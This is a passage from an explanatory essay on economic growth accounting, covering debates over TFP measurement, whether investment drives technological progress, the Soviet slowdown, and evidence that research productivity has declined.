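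Chang-Tai Hsieh challenged these estimates in 2002 by looking at prices instead of quantities. All of a country's output is somebody's income, so when the same inputs produce more, either an hour of work or a unit of capital must earn more:

growth of TFP = labour share × growth of wages + capital share × growth of the return on capital

Suppose workers and owners of capital each get half of all income. If a country only adds machines, wages might rise by 3 percent a year, but the return on each machine falls by 3 percent because machines become less scarce. The two changes cancel out, so TFP growth is zero. If instead wages rise by 3 percent a year and the return on capital stays the same, TFP is growing by 1.5 percent a year.

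On Young's account, the return on capital in Singapore should have fallen a long way. If capital grows 3 percent a year faster than output and capital's share of income stays the same, the return halves in about 24 years. Hsieh found no such fall in market returns. He calculated that Singapore's TFP grew by 2.2 percent a year, compared with Young's estimate of 0.2 percent. Over 24 years, the higher rate raises TFP by about 69 percent and the lower rate by 5 percent. Hsieh's estimates were close to Young's for South Korea and Hong Kong, and about one percentage point higher for Taiwan.

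With accurate data, the two methods must give the same answer, because they split up the same total. Hsieh concluded that Singapore's national accounts exaggerated how much the country had invested. Someone who trusts the accounts more than the market returns will side with Young. The best-known case of growth through investment therefore depends on whether the official or the market figures are wrong. Young's general point still holds for South Korea and Hong Kong, where TFP made up a modest part of very fast growth by both methods.

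### When progress arrives inside the machine

Singapore's firms bought modern machinery, much of it designed abroad, so the country's growth relied partly on new technology even if TFP growth was zero. This is called embodied technical change because the technology reaches production only when someone buys the equipment. Whether it appears in the accounts as capital or TFP growth depends on how statisticians count machines.

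Suppose an insurance office replaces ten computers with ten that are twice as fast and cost the same, and then processes more claims with the same staff. If statisticians count what the office spent, its capital hasn't changed, so the extra output is TFP growth. If they count computing speed, its capital has doubled, and the extra output is largely capital deepening. The invention then appears as TFP growth at the computer manufacturer, which may be in another country, because the manufacturer is producing twice as much computing power with the same workers.

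The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that business computers and related equipment grew by 28.6 percent a year in the 1990s. The figure is so high largely because American statisticians adjust computers for quality, so a more powerful computer counts as more capital.

Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell estimated in 1997 how much American growth came from better equipment. They took a fall in the quality-adjusted price of equipment, relative to consumer goods, as a sign that the economy had become better at making equipment in particular. That relative price fell by more than 3 percent a year between 1954 and 1990. Using a growth model with two kinds of technical progress, they attributed about 60 percent of the growth in output per hour to better equipment and the rest to progress that makes all inputs more productive.

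That 60 percent required both inventing better equipment and buying it, and there is no sensible way to say that one contributed more. A country would have missed the gain if it had stopped buying equipment in 1954, or if it had kept buying only 1954 equipment, in which case it would soon have had more of those machines than it could use. The model assumes that equipment improves at a rate set from outside, as technology does in Solow's model, so we can't tell from the 60 percent whether the improvement came from research or from experience in making equipment.

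Capital and technology are hard to separate even within the category called capital. Capital contributed 0.9 percentage points to American labour productivity growth from 1987 to 2024. Computers and other information equipment account for 0.3 of those points, software (with a little film and music) for 0.2, and research that firms own as an asset for 0.1. Everything else, including buildings, vehicles and ordinary machinery, accounts for 0.2 (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). Capital deepening in the sense of more of the same machines therefore accounts for about a tenth of the growth in output per hour.

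### Did research explain only a fifth of growth?

Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argue that AI's value will come mostly from ordinary jobs, and they start from a breakdown of this kind. They calculate that R&D accounts for only about 20 percent of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and capital deepening for about half. They attribute much of the rest to better management, learning by doing and the spread of knowledge between firms.

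The 20 percent is the estimated share of labour productivity growth that came from R&D. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 percentage points of annual TFP growth to R&D that private firms paid for. Government research adds another 0.2 points, based on two economists' estimate that it accounts for a quarter of TFP growth, which was 0.8 percent a year. Together they contribute 0.4 points of the 1.9 percent annual growth in labour productivity.

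The Bureau's 0.2 points cover only spillovers, the benefits that one firm's research brings to other firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* recommends adding the direct benefits to the firms that own the research to get the total effect. Those benefits are the 0.1 points already counted as capital. Erdil and Barnett kept them in capital, so part of what they call capital deepening is research.

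The figure for government research comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), who used sudden changes in federal research budgets to estimate it. In the May 2023 version, government-funded research accounted for about a quarter of TFP growth since the Second World War, which they lowered to a fifth by November 2024. That share is an average over a period that includes the fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s. In the December 2025 version of *The Returns to Government R&D*, the contribution is 0.19 percentage points a year for both 1990–2009 and 2010–2021, so Erdil and Barnett's 0.2 is about right.

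| Points a year | Erdil and Barnett | With the latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Private R&D, benefits to other firms | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Private R&D, benefits to its owners | counted as capital | 0.1 |
| Government R&D | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| All R&D | 0.4 | about 0.5 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Share due to R&D | about 20% | about 25% |

The Bureau rounds to one decimal place, and the numbers are so small that rounding alone could put the share anywhere from 19 to 30 percent.

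The Bureau's estimate has bigger uncertainties than rounding. To get from research spending to growth, the Bureau adds up past spending, subtracts what has become obsolete, and estimates how much each remaining dollar yields. Fieldhouse and Mertens report that studies of firms and industries usually find returns on private research of 20 to 30 percent a year, while one study that used changes in tax incentives found a return of 55 percent for society as a whole. If the true spillovers were twice what the Bureau assumes, research would explain 35 percent of growth instead of 25. Fieldhouse and Mertens assume that military research contributed nothing, because their estimates for it were too imprecise to use. The sum also omits foreign research, though American firms use foreign inventions.

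Erdil and Barnett offer a cross-check that seems weaker. The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private R&D, and in their figures capital deepening also accounts for about five times as much growth as private R&D. They take this match as a sign that the breakdown is roughly right. But firms decide how much to spend based on what they expect to earn themselves, and the 0.2 points credited to private R&D consist of benefits that go to other firms. No firm would spend money to get those benefits, so the match is probably a coincidence.

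The timing of slowdowns gives them better support. TFP growth fell from 1.3 percent a year in 2000–07 to 0.6 percent in 2007–19, while the contribution from private R&D fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percentage points. Sveikauskas (1986), reporting the Bureau's early work, likewise found that R&D had no substantial effect on the slowdown after 1973. Government research explains somewhat more, about a fifth to a quarter of the fall in TFP growth after the 1960s by Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate. Most of the ups and downs in TFP therefore came from something other than the amount of research spending. One possible cause is that research became less productive. Their accounts can't detect this because they assume that 1 percent more research capital always has the same effect.

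### The same accounts from opposite causes

The half of growth that Erdil and Barnett attribute to capital deepening would mostly have disappeared without new technology. In Solow's model, capital per worker stops rising once technology stops improving. If TFP rises by 1 percent, output rises by 1 percent, and investing the same share of output eventually raises capital by 1 percent. With a capital share of 1/3, the extra capital raises output by another 1/3 percent, which leads to still more capital. Output eventually rises by a total of 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ... = 1.5 percent.

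By this method, TFP growth of 1.09 points accounts for about 1.64 of the 1.89 points of growth in American output per worker between 1960 and 2000. Capital counts only to the extent that it grew faster than output, which added about 0.25 points. Capital's share of growth therefore falls from 42 percent to 13 percent.

The same multiplication raises the contribution of R&D since 1987 from about 0.5 points to 0.75, or a little over a third of labour productivity growth. Research would account for more than half only if it also produced much of the TFP growth that neither the Bureau nor Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute to it. If it produced all of that growth, its share would be about three quarters. Erdil and Barnett prefer to credit management and learning by doing, which is plausible, but nobody has measured those contributions in a way that would rule out foreign or military research. Their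 20 percent is best read as a low estimate of what formal American research contributed, and it doesn't imply that the other 80 percent would have happened without research.

Reassigning capital deepening to technology in this way assumes that technology advances independently of capital and that capital only responds to it. In Aghion and Howitt's hybrid model, technology and capital stimulate each other. They used the model in 2007 to show that opposite causes can produce identical growth accounts.

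Suppose two countries are both growing by 2 percent a year, with a capital share of 1/3 and 9 percent of output going to investment. In one, research becomes more productive and growth rises to 2.6 percent. In the other, investment doubles to 18 percent of output, the larger market makes innovation more profitable, and growth also rises to 2.6 percent. Once growth is steady, capital per worker grows at the same rate as output per worker. Growth accounting therefore attributes a third of growth (0.87 points) to capital deepening and two-thirds (1.73 points) to TFP in both countries, even though the whole increase came from innovation in the first and from higher investment in the second.

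This makes the OECD average look less informative. If a country is in steady growth and has a capital share of about 1/3, growth accounting will always attribute close to 68 percent of its growth to technology and 32 percent to capital, whatever caused the growth.

The two countries do differ in their ratio of capital to annual output. With a labour force growing by 1 percent a year, the ratio settles at 2.5 in the country where research improved and at 5 in the country that saved more. In the second country, capital grows faster than output for a long time before the ratio settles. Singapore's official accounts have the same pattern, so Young's figures, if they are right, are evidence of growth led by investment. In the United States, capital has outgrown output by only about 0.4 percent a year since 1987. Growth accounting can therefore rule out a large direct contribution from a rising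 ratio, but it can't show whether American innovators would have done as much research if the country had invested less.

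## Tests across countries and decades

Countries that invest a larger share of their output in ordinary capital tend to grow faster. Romer calls this one of the most robust patterns in cross-country data, and it holds even in averages over 25 to 40 years. The pattern could have two explanations. Investment may speed up technological progress, for example because firms learn from installing new machines, or rapid technological progress may encourage investment by making a country a good place to build factories. Economists have tried to separate these explanations by comparing countries, checking whether investment or technological progress came first, and looking at places where investment rose a lot. "Investment" in these tests means ordinary capital, except in one test of research effort.

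### Romer's test on 112 countries

Romer at first thought that investment made high-saving countries grow faster. He assumed that saving rates differed mostly for reasons unrelated to technology, so technology could not explain the faster growth. In 1990 he tested this idea and gave it up.

He compared growth in 112 countries between 1960 and 1985 with the share of GDP each country invested. He allowed for differences in population growth, income and government spending, and for whether a country was in Africa or Latin America. The coefficient on the investment share was 0.182, with a standard error of 0.027. A country that invested 10 percentage points more of its GDP therefore grew about 1.8 percentage points faster a year. (Romer labels this growth per person, but the average of 4.07 percent a year fits total GDP. The coefficient on investment is the same either way, because the regression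 includes population growth.)

To interpret the coefficient, suppose a country's capital is worth three years' output. Investing an extra 10 percent of GDP makes capital grow 3.3 percentage points faster. If output keeps up with capital, it also grows 3.3 points faster, and the coefficient is 1/3. If technology doesn't respond to the extra capital, output growth rises by only about 1 point at first, and the coefficient is about 0.1. It then falls towards zero as capital settles at its new level.

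Romer's 0.182 is between these values, and he concluded that investment varied partly because of technology and partly for unrelated reasons. However, a coefficient of 1/3 could arise either because better technology attracted the investment or because, as in the AK model, investment itself created enough technology to prevent diminishing returns. Output would keep up with capital in both cases.

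Romer therefore checked whether returns diminished. If investment always brought enough new technology with it, extra capital would be as productive in countries that invested a lot as in those that invested little. He found that the coefficient fell from 0.4 in the countries with the lowest investment shares to 0.2 in those with the highest. These figures are averages over all of a country's investment. For one additional percentage point of investment, his equation gives about 0.38 in the lowest-investing countries and roughly zero in the highest-investing ones.

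In a smaller sample of 90 countries, richer countries invested more, and so did countries that exported more. The return on capital fell where high investment went with high income, but not where it went with high exports. Romer argues that technology improves faster in countries open to trade, and that this improvement attracts investment and keeps the return up, while rich countries invest more for other reasons.

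He concluded that investment does not bring enough new technology to cancel diminishing returns, and that something else must be decisive for long-run productivity growth. He did not rule out a smaller effect. In the learning-by-doing models, his result counts against a φ of 1, where 1 percent more capital raises technology by 1 percent. It is compatible with a φ of 0.5, which would still give investment a very large level effect.

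The evidence for diminishing returns is also indirect. Romer inferred the return on capital from growth rates and described the exercise as exploratory. A poor country can get a high return from a few imported machines because it has much foreign technology left to copy. Returns could therefore be lower in rich countries even if investment were bringing in technology everywhere.

Romer also had evidence from American history. In Arrow's learning-by-doing model, a faster-growing labour force raises productivity growth by increasing investment and therefore learning. Across seven 20-year periods from 1839 to 1979, however, American output per hour tended to grow more slowly when the labour force grew faster. Less capital per worker would explain a fall in productivity growth of at most 0.3 percentage points for each extra point of labour force growth, but the actual fall was much larger. Seven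 periods are too few to settle the matter, but they don't support the idea that capital accumulation drives technology.

### Is machinery different?

A firm probably learns more from a new machine tool than from a new warehouse, so total investment may be the wrong thing to measure. De Long and Summers (1991), in *Equipment Investment and Economic Growth*, found that each extra percent of GDP invested in machinery and equipment between 1960 and 1985 was associated with growth a third of a percentage point faster. The association was much weaker for other kinds of investment.

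They argued that the equipment caused the growth, and estimated its social return (the gain to the whole economy) at about 30 percent a year. At that return, spending an extra 1 percent of GDP on equipment every year would raise annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points, at least until the older machines wear out. A return that high would suggest that other firms learn from the buyer's experience.

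One of their arguments for causation was that equipment tended to be cheap in fast-growing countries. If growth were merely increasing the demand for equipment, equipment should have been expensive there. This makes it less likely that growth came first, but it doesn't exclude a common cause, because a country open to trade can import cheap machines and also pick up foreign ideas.

Critics suspected that De Long and Summers had picked the regressions that gave the strongest results, and that poor countries accounted for most of the effect. De Long and Summers (1992) tested both objections with new data and reported that the link between machinery investment and growth still held. De Long also found the link over a much longer period, from 1870 to 1980. In *Productivity and Machinery Investment*, he compared six economies and concluded that high machinery investment was necessary for rapid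 productivity growth. Machinery could be necessary even if it were not enough by itself, because a country has to buy a better loom to use it.

The more serious objection was that spillovers might not be needed to explain the results. In *Reassessing the Social Returns to Equipment Investment* (1994), Alan Auerbach, Kevin Hassett and Stephen Oliner reanalysed the data and found that the link between investment and growth in OECD countries was fully consistent with Solow's model, and that evidence of excess returns in the full sample was "tenuous". Even in Solow's model, a dollar of new equipment adds more to output at first than a dollar of new buildings, because equipment wears out faster and so has to earn more.

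Temple and Voth (1998) suggested another explanation, that studies of this kind neglect industrialization. When people leave farms for factories, a country buys more machinery and its output per worker rises. Some of the growth then comes from moving workers to more productive jobs, although in a regression, all of the growth could appear to come from the machines.

### Whether investment or growth came first

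In *Is Fixed Investment the Key to Economic Growth?* (1996), Magnus Blomström, Robert Lipsey and Mario Zejan collected investment shares and growth rates for more than 100 countries and divided the years from 1965 to 1985 into five-year periods. They then checked whether growth in one period was more closely related to investment in the period before, the same period or the period after.

They found more evidence that growth preceded investment than the reverse. This fits the view that firms expand after business improves, and weakens the argument that high investment usually sets off growth.

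The order of events can still be misleading. If a new machine raises output within a year or two, the investment and the growth often fall in the same five-year period, and the test can't show which came first. The test can also miss a level effect. Suppose a country permanently raises its investment share in 1970 and grows faster until 1975. After that it has high investment and ordinary growth, so past investment appears to have no effect, although it made the country richer. And if firms build factories because they expect a new technology to succeed, investment will come before the growth that the technology causes.

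### Higher investment without faster growth

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) used post-1950 data from 15 OECD countries to test the AK model's prediction that a higher investment share permanently raises growth. He paid particular attention to producer durables (machinery and transport equipment), whose share of GDP rose substantially in each of the five largest economies.

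| Country | Producer durables, share of GDP, 1950–54 | Share of GDP, 1985–88 | Trend in growth rate, points per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4.3% | 8.0% | −0.9 |
| Germany | 4.8% | 8.1% | −1.5 |
| Japan | 3.4% | 9.8% | −1.8 |
| United Kingdom | 4.8% | 7.5% | 0.0 |
| United States | 4.4% | 7.2% | no clear trend |

If each extra percent of GDP spent on equipment permanently added a third of a percentage point to growth, American growth should have risen by almost 1 percentage point and Japanese growth by about 2, but neither did.

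American GDP per person grew at a fairly steady rate from 1880 to 1987. Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who drew a trend line through the data since 1880 and extended it to 1987. The forecast would have been only about 5 percent too high. If anything permanently raised the growth rate over that period, something else must have lowered it by nearly the same amount.

Such an offset is plausible for Japan and Germany, which grew exceptionally fast while rebuilding after the war. Their growth was going to slow however much they invested. The offset is less plausible for the United States. Jones also points out that schooling and openness to trade increased in this period, which should have raised growth.

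He then estimated how long the benefits of investment last. After a permanent rise of one percentage point in the total investment share, growth was 0.8 points higher in the same year, but the effect on growth was negligible after about six years. Output ended up about 1.06 percent higher. Solow's model predicts a gain of 1.33 percent with a capital share of 1/4 and 2 percent with a share of 1/3. The estimate is below both predictions, but it fits a lasting rise in the level of output much better than a permanent rise in the growth rate.

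Most of the estimated gain came in the first year, which is suspiciously fast. In Solow's model, with ordinary rates of depreciation, half the gain takes more than a decade to arrive. Firms also invest more during booms, so some of that first-year effect was probably growth raising investment. Jones therefore tried every value for the first-year effect from zero up to his original estimate. Whichever value he used, little effect on growth remained after about seven years.

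The equation behind these estimates assumes that the effect on growth eventually disappears, so they only help measure how long it lasts. The case against a permanent effect rests on the long-run trends and on a separate test in which Jones allowed for a permanent effect and found no evidence of one.

De Long and Summers could still be right about growth over 25 years. Jones notes that each rise in the equipment share boosts growth temporarily, so repeated rises can raise average growth for decades. The boosts stop once the share stops rising.

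Ellen McGrattan argued in *A Defense of AK Growth Models* (1998) that Jones had studied too short a period. In data going back to the 19th century, she found that investment and growth rates moved together over long periods and diverged only briefly. Her evidence weakens the claim that investment and growth no longer move together. But over a century, better technology could have raised both.

Later work has not settled the dispute. Stephen Bond, Asli Leblebicioglu and Fabio Schiantarelli (2010), in *Capital Accumulation and Growth*, used data for many countries and allowed investment to have a permanent effect. They found that a higher investment share predicted faster growth of output per worker even in the long run, as in the AK model, with both annual and five-year data. Their sample was much broader than Jones's, so catching up with foreign technology may explain part of the difference.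 A country that opens up to foreign companies may get new factories and better methods for decades, and its investment share will then predict its growth even if the better methods caused most of that growth.

A more recent study, *Long-term relationship between investment and economic growth* by Morina, Misiri and Gashi, reports a long-term causal link between investment and GDP in OECD countries from 2000 to 2020. A link between the levels of investment and GDP can't settle whether investment speeds up technological progress, because the two also rise together in Solow's model, where the investment share has no effect on long-run growth.

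Jones also tested Romer's 1990 model, in which growth depends on research effort, and it failed in both Japan and the United States. The number of Japanese scientists and engineers doing R&D more than tripled between 1965 and 1987, while TFP growth fell. So the failure of the AK model doesn't show that hiring more researchers would have raised the growth rate permanently.

### The Soviet slowdown

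By about 1960, the Soviet Union was investing more than a quarter of its output. Planners could set the level of investment without waiting for profitable opportunities, so it is less likely than elsewhere that good technology attracted the investment. If investment alone could drive technological progress, it should have done so there.

Soviet productivity grew quickly in the 1950s. Popov (2006), in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, estimates that labour productivity grew 6 percent a year and TFP 2.8 percent. TFP growth then fell in every decade and was negative in the 1980s. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and human capital.

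One explanation is that technical progress slowed. In the 2017 slides *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, Sophie Saul traces this view to Joseph Berliner and Gur Ofer, who blamed the rigidity of central planning and "soft budget constraints". A factory manager who expects the state to cover any losses has little reason to look for cheaper ways to produce.

Martin Weitzman gave a different explanation in 1970. He estimated that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in Soviet industry was only about 0.4, which means machines were a poor replacement for workers. Capital grew much faster than the workforce, so each additional machine had fewer people to run it and added less output. Growth could then slow sharply even if technology improved at a constant rate.

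It is hard to tell these explanations apart because they can produce exactly the same growth. Suppose capital per worker grows by 6 percent a year. In one version, σ is 0.4, an extra 1 percent of capital adds 0.6 percent to output at first and less later, and TFP grows by 1 percent a year. In the other, σ is 1, an extra 1 percent of capital always adds a third of a percent, and TFP growth falls over time.

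| Year | Growth of output per worker | σ = 0.4: from capital | σ = 0.4: from TFP | σ = 1: from capital | σ = 1: from TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 2.2% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 1.6% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.4 |

In a market economy, capital's share of income would help economists decide between these explanations. The Soviet Union had no market return on capital, so economists had to estimate capital's importance in production, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ), and technical progress from the same few decades of data.

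Easterly and Fischer agreed with Weitzman. They estimated a σ of 0.37 and TFP growth of about 1.1 percent a year in every decade. They argued that the Soviet Union had relied on rising capital no more than Japan or South Korea had, but suffered more because it was worse at replacing labour with capital. They also found some evidence that military spending contributed modestly to the decline.

Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a mistake in their equation that made the level of technology jump at the start of a decade whenever the rate of progress changed. For example, if the rate had fallen by one point in 1980, the equation would have applied the lower rate to every year since 1950, immediately cutting the level of Soviet technology by about a quarter. To avoid such jumps, the estimated rate of progress had to stay nearly constant from decade to decade.

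Correcting the mistake raised σ to 0.75 and made the estimates much less certain. In the corrected estimates, technical progress fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1950s to 1.35 in the 1960s, 0.61 in the 1970s and −0.14 in the 1980s. Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism in their *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), but said a modified model still gave a low σ. According to Saul, that model also shows a sharp fall in technical progress, so both explanations may be partly right.

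The estimate of σ depends on the data almost as much as on the equation. When Saul repeated Easterly and Fischer's original estimate with different figures for output and labour, it rose from 0.37 to 0.69 without Beare's correction. Bairam (1990), in *Capital-Labour Substitution and Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth*, found that σ was below 1 and falling quickly. Most of the estimates put σ below 1, but they don't establish whether it was low enough to explain most of the slowdown.

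On either explanation, very high investment failed to speed up technological progress. TFP growth was constant in Easterly and Fischer's original estimates and fell in Beare's. This is strong evidence that accumulation alone is not enough, but weaker evidence about market economies, where firms have more reason to use what they learn from new machines.

Kukić (2024), in *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, separated technical change into improvements in the efficiency of labour and of capital. He found that labour efficiency grew strongly for most of the postwar period. In a working-paper version, he dates the strongest gains to before the 1970s and attributes more of the slowdown to capital efficiency. If he is right, growth slowed partly because Soviet industry got too little out of the machines it had, a problem that buying more machines would not have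 fixed.

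## How much research each advance has taken

Funding research buys progress more directly than adding machinery does, and companies and governments have greatly increased that funding since the 1930s. "Investment" here means research spending, including research equipment.

Bloom and colleagues studied one technology at a time, choosing technologies with decades of performance records. For each, they tracked research productivity, which is yearly growth divided by research effort. Research productivity would stay constant if Romer's 1990 model were right.

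### Moore's law

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. This is a steady growth rate of about 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues measured the research effort behind this growth by adding up the relevant R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, then dividing the total by the wage of skilled workers. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

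Suppose the chip industry had 1,000 researchers in 1971, who together raised chip density by 35 percent a year. By 2014 it had 18,000, and density was still growing by 35 percent a year, so each thousand researchers now accounted for less than 2 percentage points. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. If it had stayed constant, chip density in 2014 would have been doubling every six weeks.

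Deciding which research to count was hard because companies like IBM and Samsung also worked on many other products. Bloom and colleagues counted only part of these companies' research budgets, based on the share of their patents that concerned semiconductors. Stricter and looser versions of this rule give a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Intel's figures alone would give 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that number mostly reflects Intel's own growth. Leaving out early firms that later faded, such as Fairchild, would also exaggerate the increase in research.

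### Crops, medicine, companies and the whole economy

American yields per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold from 1969 to 2009 while yield growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 52. Cotton is the exception if research on pesticides and herbicides is also counted, since effort then rose only 1.7-fold and research productivity went up.

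To measure progress in medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs that American regulators approved each year. By 2007, approvals per unit of research effort had fallen to one-eleventh of their 1970 level, but by 2014 they had recovered to one-fifth. For cancer and heart disease, they used the years of life saved by falling death rates. Research spending on a single disease is hard to find, so they measured effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but just over 1 by 2006. The decline is much smaller when effort includes all publications rather than only trials, and the productivity of cancer research had risen for about a decade before it fell.

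They also followed 469 listed companies over three decades, using sales growth as a sign of new ideas. Research effort per company rose 3.8-fold, and sales growth per unit of effort fell by a factor of 9. This is probably their weakest evidence, because companies often grow fast when young and slow as they mature, whether or not ideas are getting scarcer.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity for the United States as a whole by dividing total factor productivity (TFP) growth by research effort. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of 2 in that fall, and rising effort accounts for the rest. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund found that ideas were getting harder to find outside the United States too.

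The table gives the figures from the 2017 version, including estimates of β. Figures in brackets include research on crop protection.

| Technology | Period | Effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | 23 (5.3) | 52 (12) | 7.2 (4.5) |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | 23 (7.3) | 19 (5.8) | 6.3 (3.8) |
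| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | 6.1 (2.0) | 12 (3.8) | 6.8 (3.7) |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | 11 (1.7) | 3.8 (rose) | 2.5 (−0.9) |
| Sales of listed companies | 3 decades | 3.8 | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| US TFP | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | 3.4 |

### A rising price for each advance

To estimate β, Bloom and colleagues divided the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, 7 percent divided by 35 percent gives 0.2. For the whole economy, about 5 percent divided by 1.5 percent gives more than 3.

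A β of 0.2 means that each time chip density doubles, research productivity falls by only 13 percent. Density doubled about 21 times in this period, which reduced research productivity to about an eighteenth of its original level. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry advanced so far, even though each doubling made the next only slightly harder. For the American economy, a single doubling of TFP cuts research productivity by about 90 percent.

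In chips, each doubling of density took about 14 percent more research effort than the one before. The industry funded the extra research and kept finding the insights it needed. If chip research had stayed at its 1971 level, with λ at 1 and β at 0.2, density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, compared with an actual increase of about three-millionfold. The same calculation for the American economy, with β at 3.4 and TFP initially growing by 1.5 percent a year, gives a rise in TFP of about 60 percent over 75 years, whereas steady growth of 1.5 percent a year would have tripled it. On these figures, much of the progress depended on research budgets continuing to grow.

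The values of β also depend on the choice of λ and how the technology is measured. Bloom and colleagues assume a λ of 1. When effort and technology both grow steadily, researchers can estimate only the ratio of β to λ from the data, so if λ were 0.5, β for chips would be 0.1 instead of 0.2. If a chip's usefulness rises only with the square root of its transistor count, usefulness grows half as fast as density and β doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Differences in β between chips and corn therefore partly reflect the choice to measure chips in transistors and corn in bushels.

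### More people or more equipment?

The measure of research effort for chips, crops, companies and the whole economy is total spending divided by a wage, so its rise can't show whether laboratories ran short of people or of equipment.

If a laboratory has 50 scientists and spends as much on equipment as on their pay, its research effort is 100. If its effort rises to 1,800 over the following decades, it could have 1,750 scientists and the old equipment budget, or the same 50 scientists and 35 times the equipment spending. In the first case, ideas now take far more thinking. In the second, they now take experiments that are far more expensive, and a lack of money for equipment could have held research back.

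There is some evidence for both explanations. Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams, which suggests that people had more to learn before they could contribute. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2022) treated researchers and research equipment as complements, so that a decline in equipment makes ideas harder to find. If they are right, some of what looks like a high β is a shortage of equipment.

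The average researcher could also have become less able as the profession expanded. Measuring effort by spending should partly correct for this, because less talented researchers usually earn less and so count for less. Bloom and colleagues raise another possibility, that established firms now spend more on research to protect their market position. That would lower research productivity even if good ideas were as easy to find as ever.

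### Objections to the measure

One criticism is that constant percentage growth is too demanding a standard. The number of transistors that chip makers added in a typical year rose about three-millionfold over the period, while research effort rose 18-fold. Measured by transistors added, research became more than 100,000 times as productive. Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

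Whether progress is measured in percentages or amounts matters enormously for chips but much less elsewhere. Between 1969 and 2009, the percentage growth rate of corn yields more than halved, while yields themselves less than doubled. Farmers therefore gained no more bushels per acre each year in 2009 than in 1969, although seed research had risen 23-fold. Thomas Philippon proposed in 2022 that productivity grows by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. Measured in amounts, the productivity of American research still fell about 13-fold if TFP tripled. Bloom and colleagues also used amounts for drugs and years of life saved, and mostly found declines in research productivity there too. Percentages are the right standard for testing growth models, and arguably for living standards, since people usually think of a raise as a share of their pay.

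Another objection is that research accounts for only part of TFP growth. This makes the exact figure of 41 unreliable, but only a very large change in the role of research could account for the whole decline. For research productivity to have stayed constant, research must have produced only about 2 percent of TFP growth in the 1930s, even if it produced all of it in the 2000s. The figure could also be too high because early research was undercounted. If official figures left out half of the research people did in the 1930s, perhaps because inventors worked outside formal laboratories, the fall would be about 20-fold rather than 41-fold.

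The case studies have a different weakness, since each follows only one measure of success. Chip designers increasingly worked on saving energy, which doesn't show up in transistor counts, and crop yields depend on weather and farming methods as well as seeds. Chips and crops also have unusually good records, so they may not be typical. The whole-economy figures help with this, and they also cover progress through entirely new products, which a study of corn would miss. But they don't rule out the possibility that research on new products is as productive as ever and all the extra effort has gone into improving old ones. Bloom and colleagues think this is unlikely, because firms in a growing economy would probably have put more researchers on new products if that work were still so productive.

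### Counting patents instead

If firms keep finding ideas but something else prevents those ideas from raising output, research looks less productive by Bloom and colleagues' measure. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore studied the link from research to patents separately from the link from patents to growth. They matched patents to Census Bureau records of private nonfarm American employers to build a panel from 1977 to 2021. In their data, too, real R&D spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

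Patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by about half between the late 1970s and the 2010s. Bloom and colleagues instead divide R&D spending by skilled wages. If those wages rose faster than prices, patents per unit of research would have risen even more by their method.

Among companies listed on the stock market, however, patents per R&D dollar fell. The difference arises partly because patenting moved to other kinds of firms. Manufacturers held more than 70 percent of patents in the 1970s but 30 percent by the 2010s, as the share held by firms in wholesale, information and professional services grew. Listed companies' share of patents fell from 63 to 55 percent. Bloom and colleagues' company evidence covers only listed companies, so it misses a growing part of American invention.

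Fort and colleagues then looked at what happened when a given firm changed its research spending. A 10 percent increase in a firm's accumulated R&D came with about 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8 percent more by the 2010s. The ratio of patent growth to R&D growth is similar to λ, but for one firm rather than the whole economy, and it is still below 1.

Rising difficulty (β) should reduce the number of patents that firms get over time from the same amount of research. Fort and colleagues estimated this trend in 18 ways, using different measures of patents and research, and found a clear, steady decline in only two. But one of those two used the most obvious measures, plain patent counts and ordinary R&D spending. Even that decline is hard to interpret, because the estimated trend describes a hypothetical firm with almost no research. When extra research starts to have a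 stronger effect, the line fitted to real firms becomes steeper and has to start lower, which lowers the estimate for that hypothetical firm.

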